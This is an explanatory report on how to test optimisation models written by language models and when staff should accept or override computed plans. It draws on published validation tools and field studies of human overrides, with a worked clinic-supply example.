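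With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, OptiChat correctly answered 88.9% of 172 test questions, but only 78.4% of the "why not" questions. Newer language models may do better. About two-thirds of the errors with o3 were logic errors, in which the request to the solver was valid but didn't match what the user meant. The manager should therefore ask to see the added constraint in plain words.

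OptiChat described each model in under a minute, whereas experts typically needed 18 to 40 minutes for a feasible one. Experts judged the descriptions comparable to their own. The developers tested the tool on established models and on versions they had deliberately made infeasible, but they didn't test whether a description would reveal a silent failure. A language model might read a constraint named "reserve" and describe what a reserve rule should do instead of what the code does. Withholding the planner's original request from the language model may reduce the risk that the description merely repeats it. A specialist can also check a few sentences against the code.

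Other tools let users see the model as it is built. In *OptiAgent*, Monteiro, Fagundes and colleagues (2026) present a system that separates each problem into sets (such as the list of depots), parameters, variables, an objective and constraints, and lets users inspect every step. This layout suits a read-back. The researchers warn that a wrong formulation can give the right optimal value, but they too scored their system only on whether it gave the right value. They didn't test whether users who inspect the steps find more errors.

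### Choosing among candidate models

Most tools return one formulation, which a busy reviewer may simply accept. Straitouri, Kim and Tambe (2026), in *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models*, propose giving the reviewer several to choose from. A language model generates many candidates from the same description, some more probable than others. An evaluator, which can be the same model, ranks them by how well they fit the description. The method takes candidates from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α.

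For example, suppose five candidates, in ranked order, have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. With α = 0.2, the total must reach 0.8. The first three candidates add up to 0.75, so the portfolio must also include the fourth.

The guarantee concerns coverage. In a portfolio of k candidates, coverage is the share that would also be among the k best in the person's own ranking. It holds under either of two conditions:

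- If the evaluator ranks all candidates exactly as the person would, coverage is 100%.
- If the generator never gives a worse candidate a higher probability than a better one, and α is below 0.5, coverage is more than (1 − 2α)/k, however bad the evaluator is.

In the example, the second bound is 0.6/4 = 0.15. Coverage in a portfolio of four can only be a multiple of a quarter, so at least one of the four candidates belongs to the person's top four. This bound never guarantees more than one such candidate, and that one need not be the person's first choice. Coverage was usually much higher in the researchers' simulations.

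Both conditions are hard to meet, and an unwritten rule could cause both to fail at once. If nobody mentions South's reserve, the generator will probably tend to produce formulations that omit it, and the evaluator has no basis for ranking a formulation that includes it above the others. Using the same language model in both roles makes shared mistakes more likely.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 25 written problems, with 50 candidates for each. They scored each portfolio by its worst member, and their portfolios beat randomly chosen candidates on average. A stronger language model did the scoring and was given the reference solution, so the test doesn't show whether a supply manager would pick the right model.

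The differences between candidates may be more useful to that manager than the ranking. If the description is only that C should draw "on both depots", one candidate might require a single unit from each depot and another half from each. The manager can say which is closer to the rule's purpose without reading any algebra. If every candidate omits a rule, comparing them won't reveal the omission, so the manager still has to check the chosen formulation against the written list.

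## Testing the model and its plan before use

A reviewer who checks a formulation against a written list can miss what is absent. Running the model gives separate evidence, because the reviewer can compare its output with answers worked out another way. The clinic model that lacks the two-depot rule for C shows why this is useful. With this week's figures and all 50 of South's units available, it recommends the same plan as the correct model, at a cost of 500, so a reviewer can't detect the error from the plan.

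The table lists the tests roughly in order of increasing effort. Replaying a year of deliveries is of little use if the model gets a single clinic wrong.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny case solved by hand | A missing or reversed rule, if the answer turns on that rule | Errors that appear only with large tables |
| Extreme inputs | Missing limits, missing costs, old figures left in the code | Many figures that are wrong by a constant factor |
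| One rule removed or tightened | A rule that has no effect on the model | A slightly wrong figure, or a rule nobody thought to test |
| Independent second model | Mistakes that only one modeller made | Misreadings that both share |
| Separate check of the plan | A plan that breaks a written rule | A plan that obeys the rules but costs too much |
| Replay of past periods | Unwritten rules that staff recognise | Conditions that have never occurred |
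| Trial run | Late data, and people's reactions to the plan | Rare faults |

### Tiny cases and extreme inputs

A useful tiny case is small enough to solve by hand and has an answer that depends on the rule being tested. To test the rule about C, the reviewer can set the needs of A and B to zero. South is the cheaper source for C, so without the rule South would send all 30 units, at a cost of 240. With the rule, North must send 10 of them and the cost is 250. The faulty model returns 240, which reveals the error.

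Which cases a reviewer chooses matters more than how many. A reviewer who kept only clinic A would get 160 from both models and learn nothing about C. Each rule in the written record therefore needs its own case.

Extreme inputs are useful because the right answer is often obvious. If every need and every minimum is zero, the cost must be zero. If South's store is empty, no plan can exist, because North holds only 60 of the 100 units the clinics need. A model that still returns 500 either lacks South's stock limit or has the old figure of 50 typed into its code.

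Another extreme test is to price a route at a million, which should give the same result as closing it. Closing the route from North to A raises the correct cost to 640. If the tool had left that route's cost out of the objective, the model would treat the route as free, keep using it and report a cost of 340.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, developed checks like these into a formal set of tests. The tests are based on each number's role in the description. Extra stock, for example, can never raise the lowest possible cost, and a higher price can never reduce it. Checking the direction of a change is easy but would not catch the fault in the clinic model. When South's stock rises from 50 to 60, the faulty model's cost falls from 500 to 490, and a reviewer would expect it to fall.

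Errors of scale are also hard to catch by changing one number at a time. If the code doubles the cost of the route from North to A, the model reports 640, but its result still moves in the right direction after every change. Li and Hai suggest swapping the data of two interchangeable items. Here the reviewer gives A all of B's costs and needs, and vice versa. The names make no difference to the real problem, so the lowest cost should stay the same. The faulty code now doubles a different cost and returns 500 instead of 640, so it must contain an error. The reviewer can't include Clinic C in a swap because it has a rule of its own.

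### Removing or tightening one rule

The next test changes a single rule and solves the model again.

| Change | Correct model | Model without the rule about C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| South's stock rises to 60 | 500 | 490, and C gets nothing from North |
| Minimum for C rises from 10 to 15 | 505 | 500 |
| Minimum for C rises from 10 to 20 | No feasible plan | 500 |

A reviewer won't have the correct model's results in the middle column, because having a model known to be correct would make the test unnecessary. The last row can be checked without one. Two minimums of 20 add up to 40, but C takes exactly 30 units, so no plan can meet both minimums. If a model still returns 500, it isn't applying the minimum.

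Removing a rule is a less conclusive test. If the reviewer deletes the rule about C from the correct model, the cost stays at 500, because South's limited stock already forces 10 of C's units to come from North. An unchanged cost can mean either that the code doesn't enforce the rule or that the rule happens not to matter this week.

Lian and colleagues automated this kind of test in ReLoop. A language model first moves the numbers from the description into a data file and writes code that reads them from there. It then lists up to ten constraints, and up to ten cost or revenue terms, that the model ought to contain. For each one, the software changes the relevant number drastically and solves the model again. It multiplies capacities and costs by 0.001, demands and revenues by 100, and anything else by 0.01. It then calculates the relative change in the objective value:

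r = |z′ − z*| / |z*|

Here z* is the original value and z′ is the new one. The result falls into one of three bands:

- Below 5%, the software reports the item as probably missing, and the language model tries to repair the code.
- Between 5% and 30%, the software records the result as uncertain and changes nothing.
- Above 30%, or if a changed constraint leaves no feasible plan, the item counts as present.

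The size of the change matters as much as the threshold. Raising C's minimum from 10 to 15 changes the correct model's cost by only 1%, so a test with a 5% threshold would wrongly report the rule missing. ReLoop avoids this mistake if the language model classifies the rule as a demand, because the minimum then rises to 1,000 and the correct model becomes infeasible. If the language model classifies it as "other", the minimum falls to 0.1. The correct model's cost then stays at 500, for the same reason as when the reviewer deletes the rule, and ReLoop wrongly reports the rule missing.

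ReLoop raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on RetailOpt-190 from 22.6% to 31.1%. The entire gain came from having the language model write out the mathematics before the code. The perturbation tests did not improve accuracy, because a badly structured optimisation model can still respond plausibly when its inputs change.

The tests helped more on MAMO-ComplexLP, where mistakes are more often a single missing constraint or cost. They raised Claude's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 answers and making two correct ones wrong. One of ReLoop's safeguards, which undoes any repair that changes the objective value by more than 4%, may have limited the gain. It protects correct models from bad repairs, but it would also undo a good repair if adding what was missing raised the plan's calculated cost by more than 4%.

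### Thresholds and false alarms

Li and Hai prove that no choice of threshold can prevent false alarms without making the test useless. Suppose South's licence allows it to ship 100,000 units a week. Multiplying that limit by 0.001 gives 100, which is more than the 50 units in its store, so the cost doesn't change and the test wrongly reports the licence limit as missing. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the change in cost is exactly zero and a test with a threshold of zero never reports anything.

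False alarms are common in practice. When Li and Hai ran their own version of the 5% test on correct models based on NL4Opt, it flagged 54.9% of them. ReLoop can tolerate false alarms better than a person can because it automatically undoes many bad repairs. A reviewer who had to investigate every warning would spend time on more than half of the correct models.

Their own tests use no such threshold. They set a number to an extreme value only where the declared problem guarantees the outcome, as with the two minimums of 20 for a clinic that takes 30. On 326 correct models, the full set of tests raised no false alarms. It caught 56.1% of the errors that the researchers planted from the main types, and 40.4% of the planted errors that left the optimal value unchanged. Testing each model took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds in total.

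False alarms are harder to avoid outside the laboratory, because the tests depend on knowing the role of each number, and for a new problem a language model has to supply those roles. Li and Hai examined warnings about models that had the right optimal value and traced only 23.2% to a real structural fault. Most of the others arose because the language model had given a number the wrong role.

For new problems, their software also skips the test that tightens a rule until no plan is possible, because it has no trusted formulation from which to derive the expected outcome. This test exposes the missing rule about C most directly. A supply manager with a written list can calculate the expected outcome for the few rules that matter most.

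### Asking whether a concrete plan is allowed

The tests so far mostly compare costs. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the solver to turn parts of the model into simple questions, which a language model answers from the original description.

The first check, constraint simplification, tests one constraint at a time. The solver looks for three plans that satisfy all the other constraints. One satisfies the chosen constraint with room to spare, one meets it exactly, and one breaks it. For North's minimum, the three plans might give C 12, 10 and 9 units. The language model should accept the first two plans and reject the third. In one of the researchers' examples, a faulty program divided a warehouse's capacity by 10,000, which limited its stock to 20 units. A language model can identify from the description that a stock of 21 is allowed, and the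 disagreement with the program exposes the error.

Variable simplification helps check the objective. The software gives the language model the solver's values for all but one of the variables, and the language model works out the missing value. Given the clinic shipments, for example, it should calculate a cost of 500. The software also runs a harder version in which the language model has to find every value itself.

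VeriSimpl generates up to ten candidate programs and keeps the one that best matches the language model's answers. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 56.6% to 65.5% with GPT-4o and from 62.5% to 72.8% with DeepSeek's R1. Both language models are now old, so the improvement is more informative than the absolute accuracy.

A reviewer will care more about the programs that passed every check.

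| Average over four benchmarks | GPT-4o | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully passed programs that were correct | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Correct programs that fully passed | 34.2% | 23.0% |

The 78.5% is unreliable because the percentages for one small benchmark imply that only three programs passed there, one of them wrong. On NL4Opt, by far the largest set, 92.7% of GPT-4o's programs that passed every check were correct, as were 95.7% of R1's. An organisation could reasonably review such programs more lightly when little is at stake. Most correct programs failed at least one check, so people would still have to look at them.

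Abdul Rahman and colleagues say that wrong programs passed the checks mainly because the program and the language model's answers reflected the same misreading of the problem. In a shift-scheduling problem, for example, both relied on a wrong interpretation of "start time". The checks also start from the constraints already in the program, so none is designed to find a rule that the program leaves out. A plan generated to test North's stock limit might happen to send C nothing from North, and the language model could then reject it, but a reviewer can't count on that.

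### A second model

A second modeller who works from the written record, without seeing the first model, is unlikely to repeat all of its mistakes. The reviewer then runs both models on a range of data. The two models would agree on this week's figures, but with 60 units at South one gives 490 and the other 500, and someone has to find out why. Writing a second model can take as much work as writing the first, so it makes most sense for a formulation that the organisation will use many times.

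Agreement between the two optimisation models is weak evidence that they are correct unless they were written independently. If the same language model writes both from the same paragraph, they will probably both omit whatever the paragraph omits.

Software can also compare two models without relying on well-chosen data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, use a type of solver that handles logical statements to search for a plan that one model allows and the other forbids. For the two clinic models, such a plan exists even with this week's figures:

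- North sends 40 units to A and 10 to B.
- South sends 20 units to B and 30 to C.

The plan costs 520, so neither model would recommend it, and comparing their optimal costs would not reveal it. If neither model allows a plan that the other forbids, and both rank the allowed plans in the same order, they describe the same decision for that set of data. The method applies to linear models, and the reviewer has to repeat it when the data change.

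Zhang and colleagues used ORSMT mainly to compare the written formulation with the code that a language model produced alongside it. They tested 3,034 problems with language models of six sizes. The formulation and code matched in 43.2% of the outputs, and rebuilding one from the other raised this to 88.2%. After rebuilding, only 40.2% of the outputs both matched and gave the correct answer. In almost half of all outputs, the formulation and code matched but the answer was wrong, at least according to the benchmarks' answer keys.

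### Automated inspection and the meaning of a pass

OptArgus checks a model by comparing the description, the formulation and the code, rather than by building a second model. It was designed by Li and colleagues, who also labelled the error families in 6,292 real outputs. One language-model agent decides which of four specialist agents to call. The specialists cover objectives, variables, constraints and code, and a fixed procedure then removes duplicate findings and ranks the rest. The researchers compared OptArgus with a single agent that had the same inputs and the same list of error types.

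| Test | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| 484 correct models: no error reported | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,266 planted errors: first finding names the exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| 6,292 real outputs: F1 score | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The first row shows the clearest improvement. The single agent reported an error in more than half of the correct models, so people would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

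The F1 score combines **precision**, the share of flagged outputs that contain an error, and **recall**, the share of faulty outputs that the detector flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. About a third of the real outputs contained an error, so a detector that flagged every output would have a precision of one third and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5. The single agent's 0.521 is barely higher, and OptArgus's 0.617 is a modest improvement.

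The F1 score of 0.617 doesn't directly measure how many faulty models get through, but it allows a rough estimate. If OptArgus raises false alarms on 14.7% of the correct real outputs, as it did on the 484 correct models, then it flags about 58% of the faulty ones. About one in five of the outputs it passes would still be faulty, compared with one in three before the check.

Some failed tests prove that a model is wrong, as when it returns a plan for two minimums of 20, but a pass shows only that one test found nothing. A pass is stronger evidence when the test would probably have caught the errors that matter. Running several tests helps if they have different weaknesses. OptArgus and VeriSimpl both rely on a language model's reading of the same description, so passing both is weaker evidence than passing two independent checks.

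### Checking the plan against the original rules

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A short program or a spreadsheet can compare the six shipments with the stocks, the needs and the two minimums. The person who writes this checker should work from the written record and take the figures from their original source, because a checker that reuses the model's code or data may repeat the model's mistakes.

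In the week when South's stock rises to 60, the faulty model's plan sends C nothing from North, and the checker rejects it. This week the same model's plan correctly passes because it obeys the rule. The check therefore has to run on every plan. It takes almost no effort and can protect the clinics even when all the earlier tests have missed a fault.

The checker should also recalculate the plan's cost from the price list. Suppose the model uses 18 instead of 8 as the cost of sending a unit from South to C. It would send C only 10 units from South and report a cost of 610. The same shipments cost 510 at the listed prices, and the difference reveals a binding error.

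An unnecessary rule is harder to find this way. If the tool had wrongly added a requirement that each depot supply half of C's units, the plan would cost 505, satisfy every written rule and match the price list. The check would not show that a plan costing 500 was available.

Language-model agents can also write such checks. Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025), in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, describe a system with four agents. The first defines a standard format for solutions, so that the same tests work on models written in different ways. The second writes tests from the problem description, and the third writes a model to try them on. The fourth puts an error in that model, for instance by changing x + y ≤ 8 to x + y ≤ 7, to check whether the tests detect it. The system starts again with new tests until its own model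 passes them, which took fewer than three rounds on average.

Software engineers call planting errors to see how many a set of tests catches **mutation testing**. The researchers used 97 problems from a public benchmark and planted about 200 errors in each of two configurations. The tests caught 76% of the errors when OpenAI's o1-preview did all the work, and 69% when GPT-4o wrote the trial models. By the researchers' formula, a sample of 200 errors gives a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, so the difference could be due to chance.

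Zadorojniy and colleagues then applied the tests to nine models from the other configuration. They chose these nine because their answers differed from the benchmark's, but inspection showed that seven of the models were correct. Both incorrect models failed the tests, one because it had a reversed inequality and the other because it treated whole-number quantities as continuous. Two of the seven correct models also failed. Nine cases are too few to estimate the tests' error rate, but they show that the test may be wrong when a model fails it.

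The researchers also derive a minimum rate of detection. If the tests check the best plan or its cost, they catch an error in one randomly chosen constraint with a probability of at least d/m, where m is the number of constraints and d is the number that the best plan only just satisfies. The clinic model has seven constraints, apart from the requirement that shipments can't be negative, and its best plan only just satisfies five of them: South's stock limit, the three needs and North's minimum for C. The minimum rate would therefore be 5/7, or 71%.

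This result assumes that an error in such a constraint makes the old best plan infeasible. Raising North's minimum from 10 to 11 would do so, but deleting the minimum would leave the best plan and its cost unchanged, so tests of this week's answer alone would always miss the deletion.

A reviewer can use the same technique to check a home-made set of tests, by deleting the rule about C from a copy of the model and running every test on the copy. If all the tests pass, they don't cover that rule and the set needs another case.

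### Past periods and a trial run

All of these tests depend on written rules. Replaying past periods gives staff a chance to notice unwritten ones. The reviewer runs the model on each week of the past year, using only the figures that planners had at the time, and compares its plans with what the depots did. A dispatcher may see from one of the model's plans that it breaks an unwritten rule, such as that nobody can deliver to B on market day.

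Replay also covers combinations of stocks and needs that nobody would have thought to test. If South held 60 units in a few of those weeks, the faulty model's plans would look cheaper than the dispatcher's. Staff should explain any such saving before counting it as a benefit. The model may be missing a rule that the dispatcher followed, or the saving may be real, because dispatchers don't always find the cheapest plan.

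Past records can't show how people would have reacted to different plans. If the model had cut A's delivery in March, A might have ordered more in April, but the records contain only the orders A placed after the delivery it actually received.

A trial run can reveal such reactions. The model can first run while staff continue to plan as before. This shows whether the stock counts arrive in time and whether the vans could be loaded according to the model's plan. A few approved plans can then take effect at one clinic where a mistake would be easy to correct.

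*OptiLoop* (2026) describes an automated test based on a similar principle. The test runs a generated model briefly with a fixed counterpart and examines how the model responds to prices and penalties. It is meant to catch models that look plausible on their own but behave wrongly when they have to coordinate with others. Because the counterpart follows set behaviour, the test can't replace a trial with real clinics and drivers.

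Trials are a poor way to find rare faults. Twenty weekly plans without an error are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%, even if the coming weeks resemble the trial. A tester can trigger such a fault in a few minutes by running the model on a tiny case or tightening a rule.

The organisation should keep its tests and rerun them whenever someone changes the formulation, the solver library or the underlying language model. If the tool writes a new formulation for every request, the organisation needs to run the tiny cases, extreme inputs and plan check each time, before anyone acts on the plan.

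## Judging when to accept and when to override a plan

The reviewer has to decide which plans to use, but cannot be sure that a plan is right because it passed its tests or wrong because it looks strange. The organisation has to find out whether the reviewer's decisions are better than using every plan.

### Two kinds of mistake

**Overreliance** is accepting the tool's recommendation when it is wrong, and **underreliance** is rejecting it when it is right. **Calibrated reliance** means accepting sound recommendations and rejecting unsound ones, case by case.

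Suppose a planner reviews 200 plans, of which 170 are right and 30 are wrong.

| | Right plans | Wrong plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner accepts | 160 | 18 | 178 |
| Planner overrides | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The planner accepts 178 of the 200 plans, or 89%. These include 18 of the 30 wrong plans, so overreliance is 60%. The planner also overrides 10 of the 170 right plans, so underreliance is about 6%. If overriding always turns a wrong plan into a right one and a right plan into a wrong one, the planner reaches 172 right decisions (160 right plans accepted and 12 wrong plans overridden), compared with 170 for the tool alone.

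The acceptance rate is a poor measure of how well the planner chose, because three people could each accept 178 of these plans and get very different results.

| Reviewer | Overreliance | Underreliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides 22 wrong plans | 27% | 0% | 192 |
| The planner above | 60% | 6% | 172 |
| Overrides 22 right plans | 100% | 13% | 148 |

Someone who chose the 22 plans at random would make about 155 correct decisions on average. The planner does clearly better than that, but adds almost nothing to the tool.

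Even the gain of two depends on every override of a wrong plan producing a right one. If four of the 12 replacements are also wrong, the total falls to 168, and the organisation would have done better to use every plan unchanged.

Counting decisions also treats all mistakes as equal. At the illustrative costs used earlier, 200,000 for accepting a wrong plan and 1,000 for a needless rejection, the 12 good overrides save 2.4 million and the 10 bad ones cost 10,000. A planner who overrides too often may still be useful when accepting a wrong plan costs far more than rejecting a good one.

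### What happened when staff overrode real tools

Field studies mostly report costs or profits instead of these two rates, but they show what overrides did in ordinary work.

Warehouse packers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, receive instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by choosing a larger box. The researchers distinguish information deviations, in which the packer uses knowledge the algorithm lacks to find a better solution, from complexity deviations, in which the packer is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly. Overall, the deviations slowed packing.

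Sun and colleagues then built an algorithm that predicts which packages workers will move to a larger box, and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested it for two weeks in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, assigning orders at random to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

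Part of the fall in switching is automatic, because a packer whose instructions already name the larger box has no reason to switch. The time saved is better evidence, and suggests that the original algorithm, which prioritised filling boxes tightly, did not account for the effort of packing them.

In other settings, overrides reduced profitability. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, raising it for products whose sales were still growing but lowering it for mature and declining ones.

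Zara, the Spanish clothing retailer, gives its country managers weekly price recommendations during clearance sales. Caro and Gallien (2011) designed the pricing model with the company and tested it in Belgian and Irish stores, where it raised clearance revenue by about 6%. When Zara introduced it more widely, managers often ignored it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined the winter 2010 sales in 56 countries. Managers used the recommended price in 61.0% of cases where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% where a franchisee did.

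When managers deviated from the model, they often cut a price that it recommended leaving unchanged. Before Zara had the model, managers cut prices whenever stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and many continued to do so. In the countries with Zara-owned stores, each extra week the stock would last made a deviation about 0.9 percentage points more likely. But revenue can be highest when some stock remains unsold. The model already used the stock figures, so these overrides seem to have reflected the old goal of clearing stock more than any information that the model lacked.

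Zara later changed the managers' screen to show the revenue measure that the model maximised, but this had no clear effect. When Zara also showed each manager's own figure from the previous year, adherence among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara-owned stores. Zara made each change everywhere at once, so something else may explain part of the rise.

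Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca measured whether managers followed the model, but not what each override gained or lost. The argument that these overrides were mistakes therefore depends largely on the earlier trial, which Caro had helped to run.

### When private information makes an override pay

The results for growing products in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment suggest that overrides help with new products, where a model has little sales history to use but a merchant may know why customers want the product. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved on the forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but did harm when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives were misaligned.

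Knowing something the model lacks isn't enough, because people also introduce random error when they change a figure. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in their *Web Appendix* to a 2025 field experiment, work out when a change improves a forecast. Let ε be the error in the tool's forecast and η the change that a person makes. The error in the revised forecast is ε + η, and its variance is

Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2Cov(ε, η)

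A person's change to the plan reduces the variance of the error only if Cov(ε, η) < −½Var(η), where ε is the tool's error and η is the person's change. The changes must tend to offset the tool's errors strongly enough to outweigh the random error they add.

Suppose the tool always forecasts that C will need 30 units, but C is equally likely to need 20 or 40. The forecast is always wrong by 10, a squared error of 100. A manager who moves each forecast by 10 units removes the error when the direction is right, but doubles it to 20, a squared error of 400, when the direction is wrong. To have a lower average squared error than the tool, the manager has to get the direction right more than three times in four. With moves of 5 units, more than five times in eight is enough. A reviewer with a weak reason for a change should therefore keep the change small.

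The merchants in the 2025 experiment met this condition. They worked for a car parts chain and could change the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan and colleagues report that allowing these changes raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

Of the 17,476 products, the 10% with the highest gross margins accounted for 66% of the gain, and the top 20% accounted for 97%. In some lower-margin groups, the merchants' changes reduced profit. Yet among established products, the merchants changed about 80% of forecasts in both the high-margin and the low-margin half, so they weren't focusing on the products where their changes added the most profit. Their changes more than halved the average squared error for growing products but made almost no difference to it for established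 ones.

The two experiments don't establish that people should change a model's inputs and leave its outputs alone. Overrides lost money in the 2020 experiment and forecast changes made money in the later one, but the experiments weren't designed as a comparison. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), a paper on how people follow machine recommendations, describes the 2020 overrides as changes to demand forecasts too.

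Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when they were large. Planners' hopes for high sales could explain this pattern. A supply manager may still be right to raise a clinic's insulin forecast, because running out is much worse than having some left over.

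People can sometimes catch technical faults too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined public-service call workers who received a computed score for each case. They followed the recommendation less often when a glitch caused the wrong score to appear, presumably because the score didn't fit other information about the case. The evidence is realistic because it comes from the records of a system in use, but the faulty scores were not randomly assigned.

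### How people and AI do together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. A positive figure means the combination did better.

| Combination compared with | g | 95% interval |
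|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better one, when that was people | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better one, when that was AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

A hospital's planners could do better with a tool than without one but still do worse than if they had accepted all of its plans unchanged.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. For pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

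An optimisation solver is far better than a dispatcher at finding a cheap plan among millions, but the dispatcher is more likely to know that a road has flooded. Giving each the part it does better would make sense, but only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

The overall figure of −0.23 has other weaknesses as an argument against review. Results varied greatly between experiments. The standard for comparison was whichever did better in the same experiment, people or AI alone, and this gives the standard a slight advantage because luck helps decide which comes out ahead. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that an organisation may reasonably keep people involved when they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls. However, the researchers found signs of publication bias in the comparison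 with people alone, so 0.64 may be too high.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In the typical study, participants judged 30 cases in one session and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions where participants did find out.

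When people received feedback, the human-AI combination did somewhat better (g = 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback), though the difference was uncertain. The difference was larger when people also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, with g at 0.30 for explanations with feedback and −0.31 for explanations alone. None of the studies randomised feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman and colleagues' objection that some experiments gave participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer.

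Both analyses rely on studies published by June 2023, so they say little about advice from current language models.

### Distrust of algorithms and preference for them

People's attitudes to algorithms affect which of the two mistakes they tend to make. **Algorithm aversion** is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than people. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make errors. *Human aversion?* (2025) describes the central finding as a double standard, in which people punish an algorithm for a mistake they would forgive in a person.

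In 2019, Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, which they called **algorithm appreciation**. Participants were more likely to follow the same advice when it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two results are compatible, because people may welcome an algorithm until they see it fail.

*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) reports that Castelo and colleagues found stronger aversion to algorithms for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that aversion is often stronger among experts in the subject. An experienced dispatcher who has seen the tool send a van the wrong way may therefore reject too many plans, while a new planner who has seen no failures may accept too many.

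These labels don't always predict what people do at work. At Zara, when managers had more prices to set, those running company-owned stores departed from the model more often, while franchise managers tended to follow it slightly more often.

Losing trust after an error can also be reasonable. A wrong forecast for one product may be weak evidence that the next will be wrong. But if the clinic model lacks the rule about C, every plan it produces has the same fault, and the reviewer is right to distrust them all until someone corrects the formulation. Distrust becomes a problem if it continues after that.

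Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were less averse to using an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. Such changes are fairly harmless when the output is a single forecast, but a small change to one part of a plan can damage another part.

A language model used as an adviser can decline to answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines how this affects people's acceptance of its advice. An automated formulation tool could also decline when the description it is given seems incomplete.

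### Why a plan differs from a prediction

About 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of answers, such as judging whether a review was fake. Changing one answer did not affect the others, but the decisions in a plan depend on one another, so an override that is right about one shipment can still make the overall plan worse.

Suppose the clinic model again leaves out South's emergency reserve of 10 units. A supply manager who notices the omission is right to override the plan, and could do so in several ways.

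| Response | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut South's delivery to B by 10 | B gets 20 of the 30 units it needs | 470 |
| Cut it by 10 and send B 10 units from North | Every clinic gets what it needs | 530 |
| Change South's stock to 40 and solve again | Every clinic gets what it needs | 510 |

The cheapest response leaves B short. The second is feasible but costs 20 more than the best option, which is to take the 10 units from South's delivery to C and replace them with units from North. A person could work this out for three clinics but could hardly do so for 40 depots. A clinician who adjusts one part of a computed treatment plan can face the same difficulty.

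An override can also restrict later decisions. Zara's rules don't allow a price to rise again during the sale, and once two groups of products share a price, they must keep sharing it. A manager who merges two groups in the third week therefore has fewer pricing options in every later week. Zara's tool recalculates its revenue forecast when a manager changes a price, so the manager can at least see the expected cost.

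*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* is about recommendations that people follow only in part. The plan that would be best if followed in full may then be the wrong one to recommend. For example, the optimal clinic plan sends 10 units from North to C. If drivers usually skip trips with fewer than 15 units, C will receive too little. A plan that sends 15 units from each depot costs 505 instead of 500, but drivers will make all of its deliveries. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue more broadly that developers should consider how a recommendation changes people's decisions, instead of only trying to predict outcomes.

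Override rates are hard to compare because they can refer to different units. The 61.0% at Zara is a share of individual prices, while the 5.8% at Alibaba is a share of packages. If a dispatcher leaves each line of a 100-line plan unchanged 98% of the time, and the changes are independent, only about 13% of plans will have no edits. An organisation should therefore state whether its rate refers to plans or to single decisions.

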